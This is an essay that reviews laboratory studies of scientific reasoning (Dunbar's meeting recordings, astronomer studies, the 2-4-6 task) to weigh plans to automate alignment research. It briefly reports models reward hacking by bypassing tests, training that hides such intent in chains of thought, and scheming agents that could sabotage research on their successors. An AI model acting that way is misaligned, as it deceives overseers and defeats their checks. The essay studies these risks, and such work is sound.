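# What studies of how laboratories make discoveries imply for automating alignment research

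## The plan to automate alignment research and the question laboratory studies raise

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and how to check that they do. Since 2022, researchers at leading AI companies have proposed handing a growing share of this work to AI agents, which are programs, built on a language model, that can write and run code, read the output and choose a next step. An agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little or no human direction is called an automated alignment researcher (AAR).

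For decades, psychologists and sociologists have studied how scientists work by recording laboratory meetings, running experiments on scientific reasoning and spending months in laboratories as observers. Their studies describe practices that seem to matter for discovery, such as following up a surprising result, borrowing an explanation from a similar case, or correcting a colleague's inference in conversation. If AI agents take over alignment research, these practices may carry over to the agents, disappear, or prove unnecessary.

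### Two examples of alignment research

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they give an answer. A model working on a programming task will sometimes write that it intends to cheat, for instance by bypassing the tests that check its code, and then do so. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. In 2025, Baker and colleagues tried to prevent it by penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning contained such an intention. They found that the training hid the reward hacking without removing it. Their study is empirical alignment research, in which researchers train a model and look at what it does. Another team with a similar model can repeat the experiment.

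The other example concerns how a person can judge an answer from an AI system that knows far more than the person does. Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, on the hypothesis that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. No language model of 2018 could have kept up such a debate, so other researchers had to assess the idea mainly by thinking and arguing about it, which makes it conceptual alignment research.

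In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists both examples to distinguish the two kinds of work. The line between the two kinds moves over time. For example, now that models can argue, an experimenter can have one model defend a true answer and another defend a false one, then see which model an uninformed judge believes.

### How the plan works

Jan Leike, who then worked on OpenAI's alignment team, set out an early version of the plan in *Alignment MVP* (2022). He reasoned that humans might never solve the alignment problem once and for all, but could aim for the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. (An MVP, or minimum viable product, is the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use.) At the time the field had more promising projects than people to pursue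 them, and automation would let an organisation turn computing power into alignment progress. Leike also held that evaluating an idea is often easier than producing one, so people could pick the best of a hundred, or a million, ideas from a future model. He conceded that a system that can do day-to-day empirical alignment work can probably also speed up AI development in general, because that work looks much like ordinary machine-learning research.

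OpenAI adopted a version of this in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team with Leike as co-leader. In an interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he said he expected the machine-learning field to automate designing and running experiments anyway, but that alignment researchers would have to work out how to automate the decisions, from choosing a research direction to choosing which script to run next. Laboratory studies mostly describe decisions like these.

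Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since written the plan out step by step, in order to criticise it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, number successive generations of agents 0, 1, 2 and so on. The plan then runs as follows:

- Developers build Agent 0, which can do empirical alignment work, and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
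- Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on techniques for aligning Agent N+1.
- The results go into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, given the evidence.
- If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the workforce that assesses Agent N+2.

Proponents hope that Agent N can do the research needed to align Agent N+1, as long as each generation is only slightly more capable than the last. Each assessment also depends on the ones before it, because if Agent 0 was scheming after all, it could sabotage the research on its successor.

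In Bowkis and colleagues' account, agents do a growing share of the work. Early on, they improve scores on alignment metrics, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the targets and put the safety assessment together. Later, the agents invent metrics and whole lines of research and begin to assemble the assessments themselves, while people act rather like a funding body that reviews the results of its grants. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for a further stage, in which humans no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Having research agents as good as the best human experts would not by itself be hand-off, because people could still check the work as it came out and step in when they found a problem.

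### How far the plan has come

By January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, thought a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. Leike (2026) reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic's model Claude already wrote almost all of the research code there and did most of the reading of transcripts, which record what a model under test said and did.

In autumn 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. Its paper *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines an intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks "under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The target for 2028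 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision on both deep learning and alignment. OpenAI says it is building this system partly for alignment, because an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

The phrase "under human direction" is important in that definition because people still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Over the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in OpenAI's research organisation, but very little of the text they produced was high-level planning.

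OpenAI published newer figures in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may have learned to delegate more suitable tasks over those months, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from better models. The figures also cover AI research in general, and alignment tasks could be easier or harder.

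The same report gives mixed evidence on where ideas come from. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, however, they said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. An argument that assumes agents cannot contribute ideas at all would therefore already be out of date.

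### Which tasks people can check

Every version of the plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith includes mathematics in this category because formal methods can settle disputes. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle disputes by the time someone has to rely on the work, and human judgement has a weaker record.

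Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because the experiments run at computer speed and researchers can examine a model's internals far more freely than a neuroscientist can examine a brain. He would then use the automated researchers to test and improve evaluation methods, including those for checking conceptual work. The argument would fail if building the first trustworthy research agents already required large conceptual advances, but Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that it does not.

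Bowkis and colleagues classify individual tasks instead of fields. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, like deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so a reviewer's approval does not show that the work is right.

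A further term is useful for the trials of research agents. An outcome-gradable task is one whose success a program can score automatically. Leike concedes that automated alignment research as a whole is a hard fuzzy task, but points out that researchers have made progress in several parts of it measurable. One of his examples is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, a measure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. They let a weak model label the training examples for a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and then calculated

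PGR = (P − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's score, P is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and C is its score after training on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model 75% with weak labels and 80% with correct ones, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. An agent can try one training method after another and read off this number each time.

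The number does not show whether the method would work when humans supervise a system that is smarter than they are. That requires a fuzzy judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues are much less hopeful about such judgements than Carlsmith. They argue that developers of AI capabilities can usually measure what they want, whereas nobody can safely give a dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. Alignment researchers therefore work with proxies, and even tasks that look crisp involve small decisions about what to look for and how to read the result. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to produce errors that no reviewer detects, even when no agent is scheming. If they are right, a good part of what Carlsmith classes as normal science is harder to check than it looks.

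### The inference from laboratories to alignment

When reviewers cannot fully check a piece of research, they lean on what they know about how it came about. Carlsmith calls this process-focused evaluation. People usually have some grounds to believe that a human colleague is trying to do good work, and such grounds are harder to come by with an AI system. Studies of laboratories bear on the plan at this point, because they describe the process by which human researchers have arrived at results that held up. A critic of automation might reason from them like this:

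1. A practice seen in laboratories contributes to discovery.
2. Alignment research needs what that practice supplies.
3. AI agents lack the practice, or their use removes it from the research group.
4. Nothing else supplies the same thing.

Together, the four premises imply that automation on the present plan would deprive alignment research of something it needs. This conclusion follows only for practices where all four hold. That can differ between practices, since agents might, for example, be good at drawing analogies but poor at following up surprises.

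Observation alone is not enough to show that a practice contributes to discovery. What psychologists call an in vivo study, which records scientists reasoning at their real work, can show that successful groups use a practice, but unsuccessful groups may use it just as often. Comparing groups helps, and so do controlled experiments, which let researchers vary the practice and hold the rest constant, though usually with set tasks far simpler than science.

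The best evidence on whether alignment research needs the same thing comes from accounts of how particular alignment findings came about. The answer also depends on working conditions. A biologist who has to wait weeks for a result has good reason to choose carefully which anomaly to pursue, while someone whose experiments take an hour might try everything. But an error in a safety assessment can do much more harm than a failed experiment in biology, and there may be no chance to correct it.

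The claim about AI agents has two parts, which need different evidence. Researchers can test directly whether agents lack a practice, for instance by seeing whether an agent changes course after an unexpected result, and Anthropic has run trials of whole automated alignment researchers. Finding out whether the use of agents removes a practice among people requires studying research groups through surveys, publication records or observation. At OpenAI, for example, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers got help with their experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026 because agents now do much of the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped the sessions. OpenAI reports this as a bottleneck removed, which it may well be. It could also mean that colleagues have fewer chances to point out that an experiment does not show what its author thinks, and attendance figures are not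 enough to tell which interpretation is right.

A defender of the plan can accept all of this and still reject the last premise, that there is no substitute. Leike rejects it for research taste, the sense of which questions and results are worth pursuing. He argues that models without taste could try many things, filter the findings afterwards, and replicate the most interesting results many times. He adds that his colleagues spend only a very small fraction of their alignment research time on decisions of taste. That is weak support, since a five-minute decision can determine what a team does for the next six months.

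A reader who commented on Leike's essay raised a harder problem for replication. The reader argued that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, whereas copies of one model, or closely related models, would tend to make the same mistakes. A possible answer is that people will go on reviewing the important results for some time and can adjust their instructions to the agents when they see an error recur, but this helps only with errors that people notice. Useful evidence would therefore include how often different models go wrong on the same questions, and whether findings that agents have replicated many times also pass a held-out test that the agents never saw while developing the method.

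## Recordings of laboratory meetings in molecular biology

In 1991 and 1992 the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a large American university, taping their weekly meetings. Until then, most of what psychologists knew about scientific reasoning came from experiments with students or from the notebooks and diaries of past scientists. Dunbar wanted to record scientists' reasoning before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

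In *How scientists think* (1997), Dunbar reports that the scientists paid close attention to unexpected findings, drew many analogies with similar cases, and often reasoned as a group, with one person's conclusion becoming another's starting point. He believes these habits make discoveries more likely. The critic's argument against automating alignment research begins with the same belief, and Dunbar's recordings are some of the most direct evidence for it.

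### How Dunbar recorded the laboratories

To find leading laboratories to study, Dunbar consulted several scientists, including a Nobel laureate, and searched the literature. He settled on six laboratory heads with international reputations, all of whom agreed to take part. After interviewing them about their plans, he chose the four most suitable laboratories. Laboratory A, which worked on immunology, had 22 postdoctoral researchers. The others had three or four each and worked on a new type of bacterium (B), parasites (C) and HIV (D). Dunbar followed projects that had just started or were about to start, so neither he nor the scientists could know which would succeed.

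He spent the first four months getting to know the people, reading grant proposals and drafts, and looking for when new ideas appeared. Many appeared at the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results and the others, including the head of the laboratory, ask questions and suggest interpretations or further experiments. People at these meetings already explain their reasoning to each other, so a tape recorder captures much of it without anyone having to think aloud for a psychologist.

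Before a meeting, Dunbar asked the presenter what the hypothesis was, what the data meant and what the next step would be. He taped the meeting and interviewed the presenter again after it to find out what had changed. By the end of the year he had data on 19 projects. Two people with a background in molecular biology transcribed the tapes. Coders labelled each statement, roughly a clause or a sentence, with the kind of reasoning it contained and the experiment it referred to. Independent coders checked how reliable the labels were.

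Lisa Baker, a student of Dunbar's, analysed some of the tapes for her master's thesis. In *How Scientists Reason*, Baker (1994) notes that researchers probably also theorised outside meetings, in private conversations and when working alone. The interview beforehand may also have had an effect, since a scientist who has just told a psychologist what to expect may be quicker to notice that something else happened.

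### Attention to unexpected findings

In many experiments, students had ignored evidence against their hypothesis. Baker and Dunbar checked whether working scientists do the same. They analyzed four meetings of Laboratory A, at which two postdoctoral researchers each presented twice, and treated the result of each experimental condition as one finding. Dunbar's chapter lists 70 conditions, of which 22 had expected results, 18 had unexpected results and 30 were exploratory, meaning the scientist had made no prediction. Other members of the laboratory started 23 exchanges with the presenter about expected findings and 176 about unexpected ones.

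Dividing these totals by the number of findings gives 1.0 exchange per expected finding and 9.8 per unexpected one, but 9.8 is too high. Baker's thesis covers the same meetings and has the same exchange totals, but she counted 27 unexpected findings and 21 without a clear prediction. Dividing the 176 exchanges by 27 gives 6.5 per unexpected finding. The two counts probably differ because the presenters had a hypothesis beforehand for only 18 of the 27 findings. Dunbar seems to have moved the other nine into the exploratory group but kept the total of 176 exchanges for the remaining 18.

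Baker's counts are below, with the rate per finding in brackets. A reasoning block is a set of consecutive statements in which speakers reason about one finding.

| | 22 expected findings | 27 unexpected findings |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges started by colleagues | 23 (1.0) | 176 (6.5) |
| Presenter's reasoning blocks | 43 (2.0) | 164 (6.1) |
| Colleagues' reasoning blocks | 4 (0.2) | 91 (3.4) |
| Presenter's new hypotheses | 0 | 19 (0.7) |
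| Colleagues' new hypotheses | 0 | 22 (0.8) |

When nobody had asked them anything, the presenters produced 87 reasoning blocks about unexpected findings and 34 about expected ones. The evidence about their colleagues is weaker. Colleagues started significantly more exchanges about unexpected findings. They also reasoned much more about unexpected findings in total, but this difference was not statistically significant because a few findings attracted most of the discussion and many attracted little or none. Baker describes a core of four to ten findings that the group discussed at length.

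The totals can also exceed the number of exchanges, because an exchange that touched on several conditions counted once for each of them. Baker chose one of the two presenters because that presenter had made an important discovery at one of his meetings, so the sample includes at least one unusually eventful discussion.

The scientists rarely tried to explain surprising results away. They did so in only 18 of the 255 reasoning blocks about unexpected findings, for instance by arguing that someone had carried out the experiment incorrectly. In 161 blocks, they tried to make theoretical sense of the result. New hypotheses followed 14 of the 27 unexpected findings. The presenter had a hypothesis for 18 of the 27, and new hypotheses followed eight of the ten findings that contradicted it and four of the eight that were consistent with it. A result can be consistent with a hypothesis and still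 be a surprise, as when a molecule protected mice from radiation, as predicted, but far more strongly than the scientist had thought. With so few cases, the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

### Surprises that the scientists left alone

Nearly half of the unexpected findings produced no new hypothesis. According to Dunbar, whether scientists ignored a surprise depended on the stage of the project and on whether the surprise concerned a core or an auxiliary hypothesis. Core hypotheses are central assumptions of the field, while auxiliary hypotheses are assumptions scientists make to get an experiment to work, such as that a certain temperature suits the cells. Early in a project, scientists followed up surprises about core hypotheses but ignored those about auxiliary ones. Late in a project, they attended to both. This seems sensible, because early experiments often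 fail for dull reasons, whereas a surprise from a procedure that has worked for months needs an explanation. Dunbar does not say how many cases his account rests on.

Baker found that 11 of the 27 unexpected findings came from control conditions, which scientists run for comparison with the condition that interests them. All six findings that both contradicted the hypothesis and came from outside the controls led to new hypotheses, as did six of the 14 that met only one of these criteria and two of the seven that met neither.

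Baker warns that neglecting controls can easily backfire, because an odd result in a control may mean that the whole procedure has gone wrong. Alignment researchers could make the same mistake. Suppose they train one model on examples of deception, keep a second model without that training as the control, and the control deceives people too. If they overlook this, they will blame the training for behaviour that was already there.

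Goals and background knowledge mattered as well. One researcher in Laboratory A did not pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications very hard because he was looking for a cure for a disease. Other findings led nowhere because nobody at the meeting could think of an explanation. Baker argues that scientists have to be selective because surprises are common and each one they follow up produces more. AI agents that run experiments quickly and cheaply would reduce the need to be selective, but someone or something would still have to notice that a result is odd.

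### How often results contradict predictions, and what happens next

Popular accounts of Dunbar's work often state that more than half of the results in the laboratories he studied were unexpected. Times Higher Education reported this from one of his conference talks. The scholarly source is *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004), which Dunbar co-authored. It covers 12 meetings, four from each of three laboratories whose research topics match those of B, C and D. The scientists discussed 28 projects and 165 experiments with 417 results, of which 223 (53%) were inconsistent with their predictions.

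Baker's figures for Laboratory A agree with this if we exclude findings without a clear prediction. Of the remaining 49, 27 (55%) were unexpected, but those 27 are only 39% of all 70 conditions. Fugelsang and colleagues sorted every result as consistent or inconsistent, with no exploratory category, so "more than half" is best understood as describing experiments in which the scientist had predicted something.

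Their paper is also useful because it follows the inconsistent results over time:

- At first, the scientists blamed the method for 196 of the 223 results, suspecting for example a wrong incubation temperature. They offered a theoretical explanation for the other 27.
- They followed up 154 of the 223, using the same method, a modified one or a similar control in another experiment.
- In 84 cases the inconsistent result came back.
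- For those 84, the scientists now gave 51 theoretical explanations and 33 methodological ones.

The share of explanations that were theoretical rose from 12% to 61% once a surprise had recurred. In interviews after the meetings, the scientists said they were cautious at first because experimental methods have a high error rate. Their caution was justified, since 70 of the 154 follow-ups did not reproduce the surprise. However, they never followed up 69 of the inconsistent results, which may have included some discoveries.

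These scientists often blamed the method, but those in Laboratory A spent little time explaining results away. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Baker counted stretches of talk by their purpose, while Fugelsang and colleagues recorded which kind of explanation the scientists gave for each result. A scientist can suspect the incubator in one sentence and then discuss for ten minutes what the result would mean if it were real. The studies also covered different laboratories.

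According to Times Higher Education, Dunbar told his audience that he never saw anyone propose a theory on the basis of one unexpected finding. That is a little too strong, given the 27 results that got a theoretical explanation the first time they appeared. But scientists usually doubted the result and repeated the experiment before revising the theory. Even then, they rarely rejected it outright. Baker saw scientists abandon a theory only twice in her four meetings, and one of them had first tried a different experimental technique to try to save it. More often they added detail to a hypothesis that had been vague.

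Dunbar later extended the recordings to eight laboratories at two universities. *"On-Line" Inductive Reasoning in Scientific Laboratories* (Dunbar, 1997), a short conference paper based on more than 50 hours of tape, describes the order in which the scientists tried different kinds of reasoning. They first tried to classify a result under a known concept, which often let them tell whether the experiment had worked. If that failed, they looked for a chain of causes connecting the result to something familiar, often using an analogy. They proposed a new concept only when neither attempt accounted for the result, and then put the new concept through the same steps.

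These sequences give a standard for evaluating an AI agent. An agent would do worse than the biologists if it revised its hypothesis after every odd result, or if it attributed every odd result to a bug and moved on.

### Analogies and the gene databases that supplied them

Stories about great discoveries often feature an analogy with something remote, as when Ernest Rutherford is supposed to have understood the atom by thinking of the solar system. To see what working scientists do, Dunbar analysed 16 meetings, four from each laboratory. He counted an analogy when a speaker used knowledge of one thing to explain or change an idea about another, but not when the speaker merely said that X is like Y.

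The scientists drew 99 analogies, about six per meeting. Forty compared things within the same organism, and 57 compared one organism with another, for instance the Ebola virus with the herpes virus. Only two came from outside biology. In one of these, a scientist warned that a technique for copying DNA will produce a correct-looking result by chance if one runs it often enough, just as a monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce Shakespeare. By the standard of this field, then, 97 of the 99 were near analogies and two were distant. The purposes varied:

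| Purpose | Same organism | Other organism | Outside biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 23 | 20 | 2 |
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | 20 | 0 |
| Design an experiment | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Fix an experiment | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The scientists used both distant analogies to explain a point to colleagues. Their hypotheses came mostly from analogies to other organisms. For example, if a gene in the malaria parasite is similar to a clam gene whose function is known, the parasite's gene may well have the same function.

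Counts like these cannot rule out that a rare distant analogy matters more than dozens of near ones, since the sixteen meetings might not have included one. Dunbar replies that the taped discovery described below involved no distant analogies, and that historians now doubt whether the analogy with the solar system played any part in Rutherford's discovery. He suspects that scientists often think of such analogies afterwards, when they have to explain a discovery to an audience.

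How the scientists found their analogies is at least as relevant to automation. For comparisons within an organism, they relied on memory. Of these 40 comparisons, 31 referred to a specific earlier case, and 22 of those cases were experiments from their own laboratory. Only six of the 57 comparisons between organisms referred to a specific case. For 31 of the 57, the scientists had sequenced their gene and searched a computer database for genes with a similar sequence. If they found one whose function was known, they inferred that their own gene might do the same thing, and they could also borrow the methods earlier researchers had used to study it. Of these 31 database analogies, 17 resulted in borrowed methods, ten concerned a biological mechanism and four concerned problems with a method.

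In the early 1990s, a machine already supplied the material for almost a third of all the analogies at these meetings. It did something that people otherwise do from memory, and in experiments people find it very hard to think of a helpful case from outside the problem they are working on. The scientists still had to decide what carried over from one gene to the other.

The search was possible because biologists write down every gene in the same four-letter code, so a computer can find similar genes by comparing their sequences. Dunbar expected such searches to work in other fields only if those fields could record their knowledge in a similarly structured way. Alignment research has no such code for its findings. A language model that has read the literature might not need one, but it would have to recognise when two experiments share a structure even though they look different. *The in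 vivo/in vitro approach to cognition* (Dunbar and Blanchette, 2001) reports that scientists at laboratory meetings often made that kind of match, whereas participants in many psychology experiments relied on superficial resemblance.

### Disagreement over what the data show

The clearest example of colleagues correcting each other comes from a single talk in the HIV laboratory. A postdoctoral researcher presented five sets of findings and drew 11 inductions (general conclusions about how the virus works) from them. Colleagues changed or rejected seven of these, narrowing three, broadening one, replacing two and discarding one. Dunbar writes that such challenges were ubiquitous in all four laboratories, though he gives figures only for this talk.

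Dunbar also counted how often colleagues in the HIV laboratory reasoned jointly. In 30% of inductions and deductions, different people supplied different premises, and 12% involved more than two people. He thinks this shared reasoning is valuable because individuals find it hard to think of other interpretations of their own data, while a colleague who knows slightly different things will see the same data differently. But groups in brainstorming experiments usually do no better than individuals. He attributes this to the participants being strangers with no common background and the problems requiring little knowledge.

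These figures do not show whether the colleagues were right. Narrowing a conclusion improves it if the original went too far and weakens it otherwise, and Dunbar did not check the seven changes against later results. The figures do show that other people altered most of what one scientist concluded, which a published paper would not reveal.

Questions seem to have been particularly effective. In an earlier chapter, *How scientists really reason* (1995), which the blog xcorr quotes at length, Dunbar writes that answering a question forced scientists to think about their research at a different level. He also writes that less experienced scientists held on to a hypothesis more readily than experienced ones, and that scientists' concepts changed significantly when the findings were surprising, the researcher believed they were not due to error, and other members of the group challenged the researcher's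 interpretation. If this is right, a research agent that notices anomalies but is never challenged on its interpretation of them would meet only some of the conditions for changing its concepts.

### A discovery on tape

Dunbar tape-recorded one of Laboratory A's discoveries as it happened. He changed the names of the diseases and left some details vague to protect the laboratory's anonymity, but the course of the reasoning is clear.

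A postdoctoral researcher was studying how B-cells, a type of immune cell, cause an autoimmune disease. The project rested on analogies. Twenty years earlier, someone had noticed that a disease in rabbits, which Dunbar calls CVX, resembled a human one, and the researcher was studying CVX in hamsters because his laboratory had good facilities for them. In one experiment he compared B-cells that cause CVX, a disease of the heart, with B-cells that cause a disease of the joints. B-cells normally cannot get into the heart or the joints. He found both types in both places, although everyone had assumed that each type was attracted to its own organ and started the disease when it got there.

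When he presented this, the head of the laboratory asked how it had happened, and the researcher did not know. The head then asked more specifically what the two types of cell had in common that let them enter the heart. The researcher recalled experiments by a colleague in the same laboratory and concluded from the comparison that both types carried a chemical modification called methylation. The head and several others then built a causal explanation from this, each adding an inference to the last.

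The explanation did not fit some of the other results, so the group tried again. This time they dropped the assumption that a single mechanism both brings the cells into an organ and starts the disease, and proposed a separate mechanism for each. Someone then compared the new model with the human disease, and the group adjusted the model to fit. The result had implications for whole classes of autoimmune disease, and the people in the room shouted with excitement when they realised this. Others then suggested further experiments, and one compared methods to explain why a rival laboratory had missed the discovery.

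All the practices that Dunbar describes appear in this episode. The surprise raised the problem, the more specific question led the researcher to a relevant comparison, and the comparison came from inside the laboratory. But this is only one episode, and nobody can rerun the meeting without the head's question to see whether the researcher would have found the answer alone a week later.

One week, one month, three months and nine months after the meeting, Dunbar asked the researcher how he had made the discovery. The researcher never mentioned the analogies from the discussion or that several people had done the reasoning together. Dunbar reports that other scientists had also forgotten key parts of their reasoning as little as two days after a meeting or a discovery, and were very surprised when they saw the transcripts. Many of the steps were not in the laboratory notebooks either.

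Scientists' memories of how they found something therefore deserve little weight, and this applies to alignment researchers as much as to biologists. Colleagues whom an alignment researcher leaves out of the story of a result may still have contributed a good deal. AI agents have an advantage here because developers can store everything the agents write while they work. But the stored text is reliable only if it reflects how the agent reached its conclusion. A 2025 experiment on reward hacking by Baker and colleagues (a different Baker) showed that training can make a model's written reasoning hide what the model is doing.

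### Successful and stalled projects

Dunbar chose only leading laboratories and had no control group, but the laboratories' projects went very differently during the year. His chapter gives enough detail to compare them roughly.

Laboratory C did best, since all four projects he followed there led to significant breakthroughs. In Laboratory A, two of four projects produced discoveries, one failed and one made little progress. In Laboratory B, one of the two projects he analysed resulted in two publications but did not reach its goal, and the other barely advanced. He gives no tally for Laboratory D, but says its work led to a new model of part of how HIV operates.

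Over four meetings each, the scientists in laboratories A, B, C and D drew 25, 30, 31 and 13 analogies respectively. B, the least successful laboratory, drew almost as many as C, the most successful, and D did well with fewer than half as many. The number of analogies therefore does not explain the difference in results. Disagreement does not seem to explain it either, because Dunbar observed challenges to people's conclusions in every laboratory, including B. Four laboratories are too few for a proper test. Both practices may be necessary for discovery, and B may have lacked something else. But the comparison does not show that more of either practice brings more discoveries.

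The 1995 chapter does compare groups by their members' backgrounds. In the passages that xcorr quotes, Dunbar writes that scientists whose colleagues all had similar backgrounds dealt with problems by adjusting the experiment, for instance by raising the temperature or changing a chemical's concentration. They drew few useful analogies because, when everyone knows the same things, the group "will not provide more information to make analogies than a single individual". He recommends that members of a group have different but overlapping backgrounds, and that when they run into trouble they use both local analogies (roughly, comparisons within an organism) and regional analogies (roughly, comparisons between organisms).

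Some retellings go further than Dunbar did. The Wilson Quarterly (2010), summarising an article by Jonah Lehrer in *Wired*, reported that laboratories solved problems much more efficiently if they included researchers from unrelated fields. Dunbar recommended overlapping backgrounds, and the 1997 chapter describes colleagues with shared goals and only slightly different knowledge. Another retelling claims that the stalled laboratories used only local analogies. The quoted passages do not support this, since they describe scientists who changed their experimental settings where others would have looked for an analogy. Dunbar's own claim about backgrounds is plausible, but it too depends on comparing a few laboratories that also differed in size, topic and leadership.

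If the claim is correct, it counts against research groups made of many copies of one AI model. The copies have the same training, so by Dunbar's reasoning a hundred of them would have little more to draw on than one, unless their developers gave them different information or tools.

Dunbar attributes these scientists' productivity to their choice of topics rather than their reasoning habits. He found the same kinds of reasoning in their routine work as in their breakthroughs. The scientists worked on difficult questions for which few techniques existed, and combined risky experiments with safer ones. Dunbar did not record any cautious laboratories for comparison, so this explanation is also untested. Choosing what to work on is a matter of research taste, so if he is right, taste could account for much of the difference between a leading laboratory and an ordinary one, even if researchers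 spend little time choosing topics.

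## Other recorded research teams and controlled experiments on surprise, analogy and dissent

Psychologists have recorded astronomers, a physicist, psychology research groups and the team that ran two rovers on Mars to see whether scientists in other fields reason like the molecular biologists Dunbar studied. They have also run experiments to test whether the practices cause better results, usually with students who spend an hour or two on an unfamiliar puzzle. Schunn and Trafton write in *The Psychology of Uncertainty in Scientific Data Analysis* that psychologists of science have often chosen situations with far less uncertainty than real research.

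### Scientists looking at their own data

In *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton describe filming two astronomers for 53 minutes and a physicist for 15 while the scientists analysed their own data in their offices. The astronomers wanted to know how gas moves through a ring-shaped galaxy. The physicist, who thought aloud for the recording, was checking his computer model of a laser striking a pellet.

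Two coders marked each feature of the data when someone first mentioned it and judged whether it was anomalous or expected. They relied on remarks such as "That's odd", on what they had learned from textbooks and interviews, and on whether the scientist questioned the feature. The astronomers remarked on 27 features, of which nine were anomalous, and the physicist on nine, of which four were. The coders then counted how often the scientists came back to each feature. The averages per feature were:

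| | Astronomers | Physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalies, while looking at the same image | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Expected features, same image | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Anomalies, in later images | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Expected features, later images | 0.6 | 5.2 |

The scientists proposed an explanation for most anomalies almost immediately, and rarely did so for expected features. Some anomalies were hard to set aside. For example, the astronomers noticed a large cloud of hydrogen in which no stars seemed to be forming. After several hypotheses and two new images, they agreed they could not ignore it, and one of them then suggested that they "gloss over it". They moved on to other features but kept returning to the cloud, and were still discussing it about 20 minutes after first noticing it. By the end they had proposed four more hypotheses and considered collecting more data.

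The coding exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A feature counted as anomalous if a scientist questioned it, and people are likely to keep talking about something they have questioned. A recording also misses anomalies that nobody mentioned. The study covered only three scientists and 13 anomalies, so it mainly shows that attention to surprises is not limited to biologists or to meetings.

The astronomers and the physicist checked surprises differently from Dunbar's biologists, who usually repeated the experiment. Repetition would have been slow and expensive for the astronomers and the physicist. The astronomers knew their data were noisy and called one telescope "that piece of garbage", but they pursued the anomalies anyway. They compared each one with neighbouring parts of the same image and looked for evidence in the image before turning to theory. The physicist trusted his model more.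 When a peak he expected did not appear, he changed the scale of the display until he could see it. That was reasonable, since a small peak is easy to miss, but a researcher who keeps adjusting the display only when a result is unwelcome will tend to find what he expected.

### Experiments on contrary evidence

Psychologists had long suspected that people do the opposite, looking for support for their ideas and neglecting evidence against them. The best-known demonstration is the 2-4-6 task, which Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter says 2, 4, 6 follows a rule. The participant proposes other sets of three numbers, hears whether each one follows the rule, and announces the rule when confident of it. Many people guess "even numbers going up by two", try 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" each time and announce their guess. The actual rule is that the numbers increase. Proposing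 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks the guessed rule and still gets a "yes". Many psychologists took the result as evidence of this tendency, which is called confirmation bias.

The task is weaker evidence for this than its fame suggests. Trying cases that fit a hypothesis is a good way to find out that it is too broad, because some of the cases will fail. But in this task the usual guess is too narrow, so the cases that fit it also fit the real rule. People who try only such cases never get an unexpected answer, so the task provides little evidence about how people respond to one.

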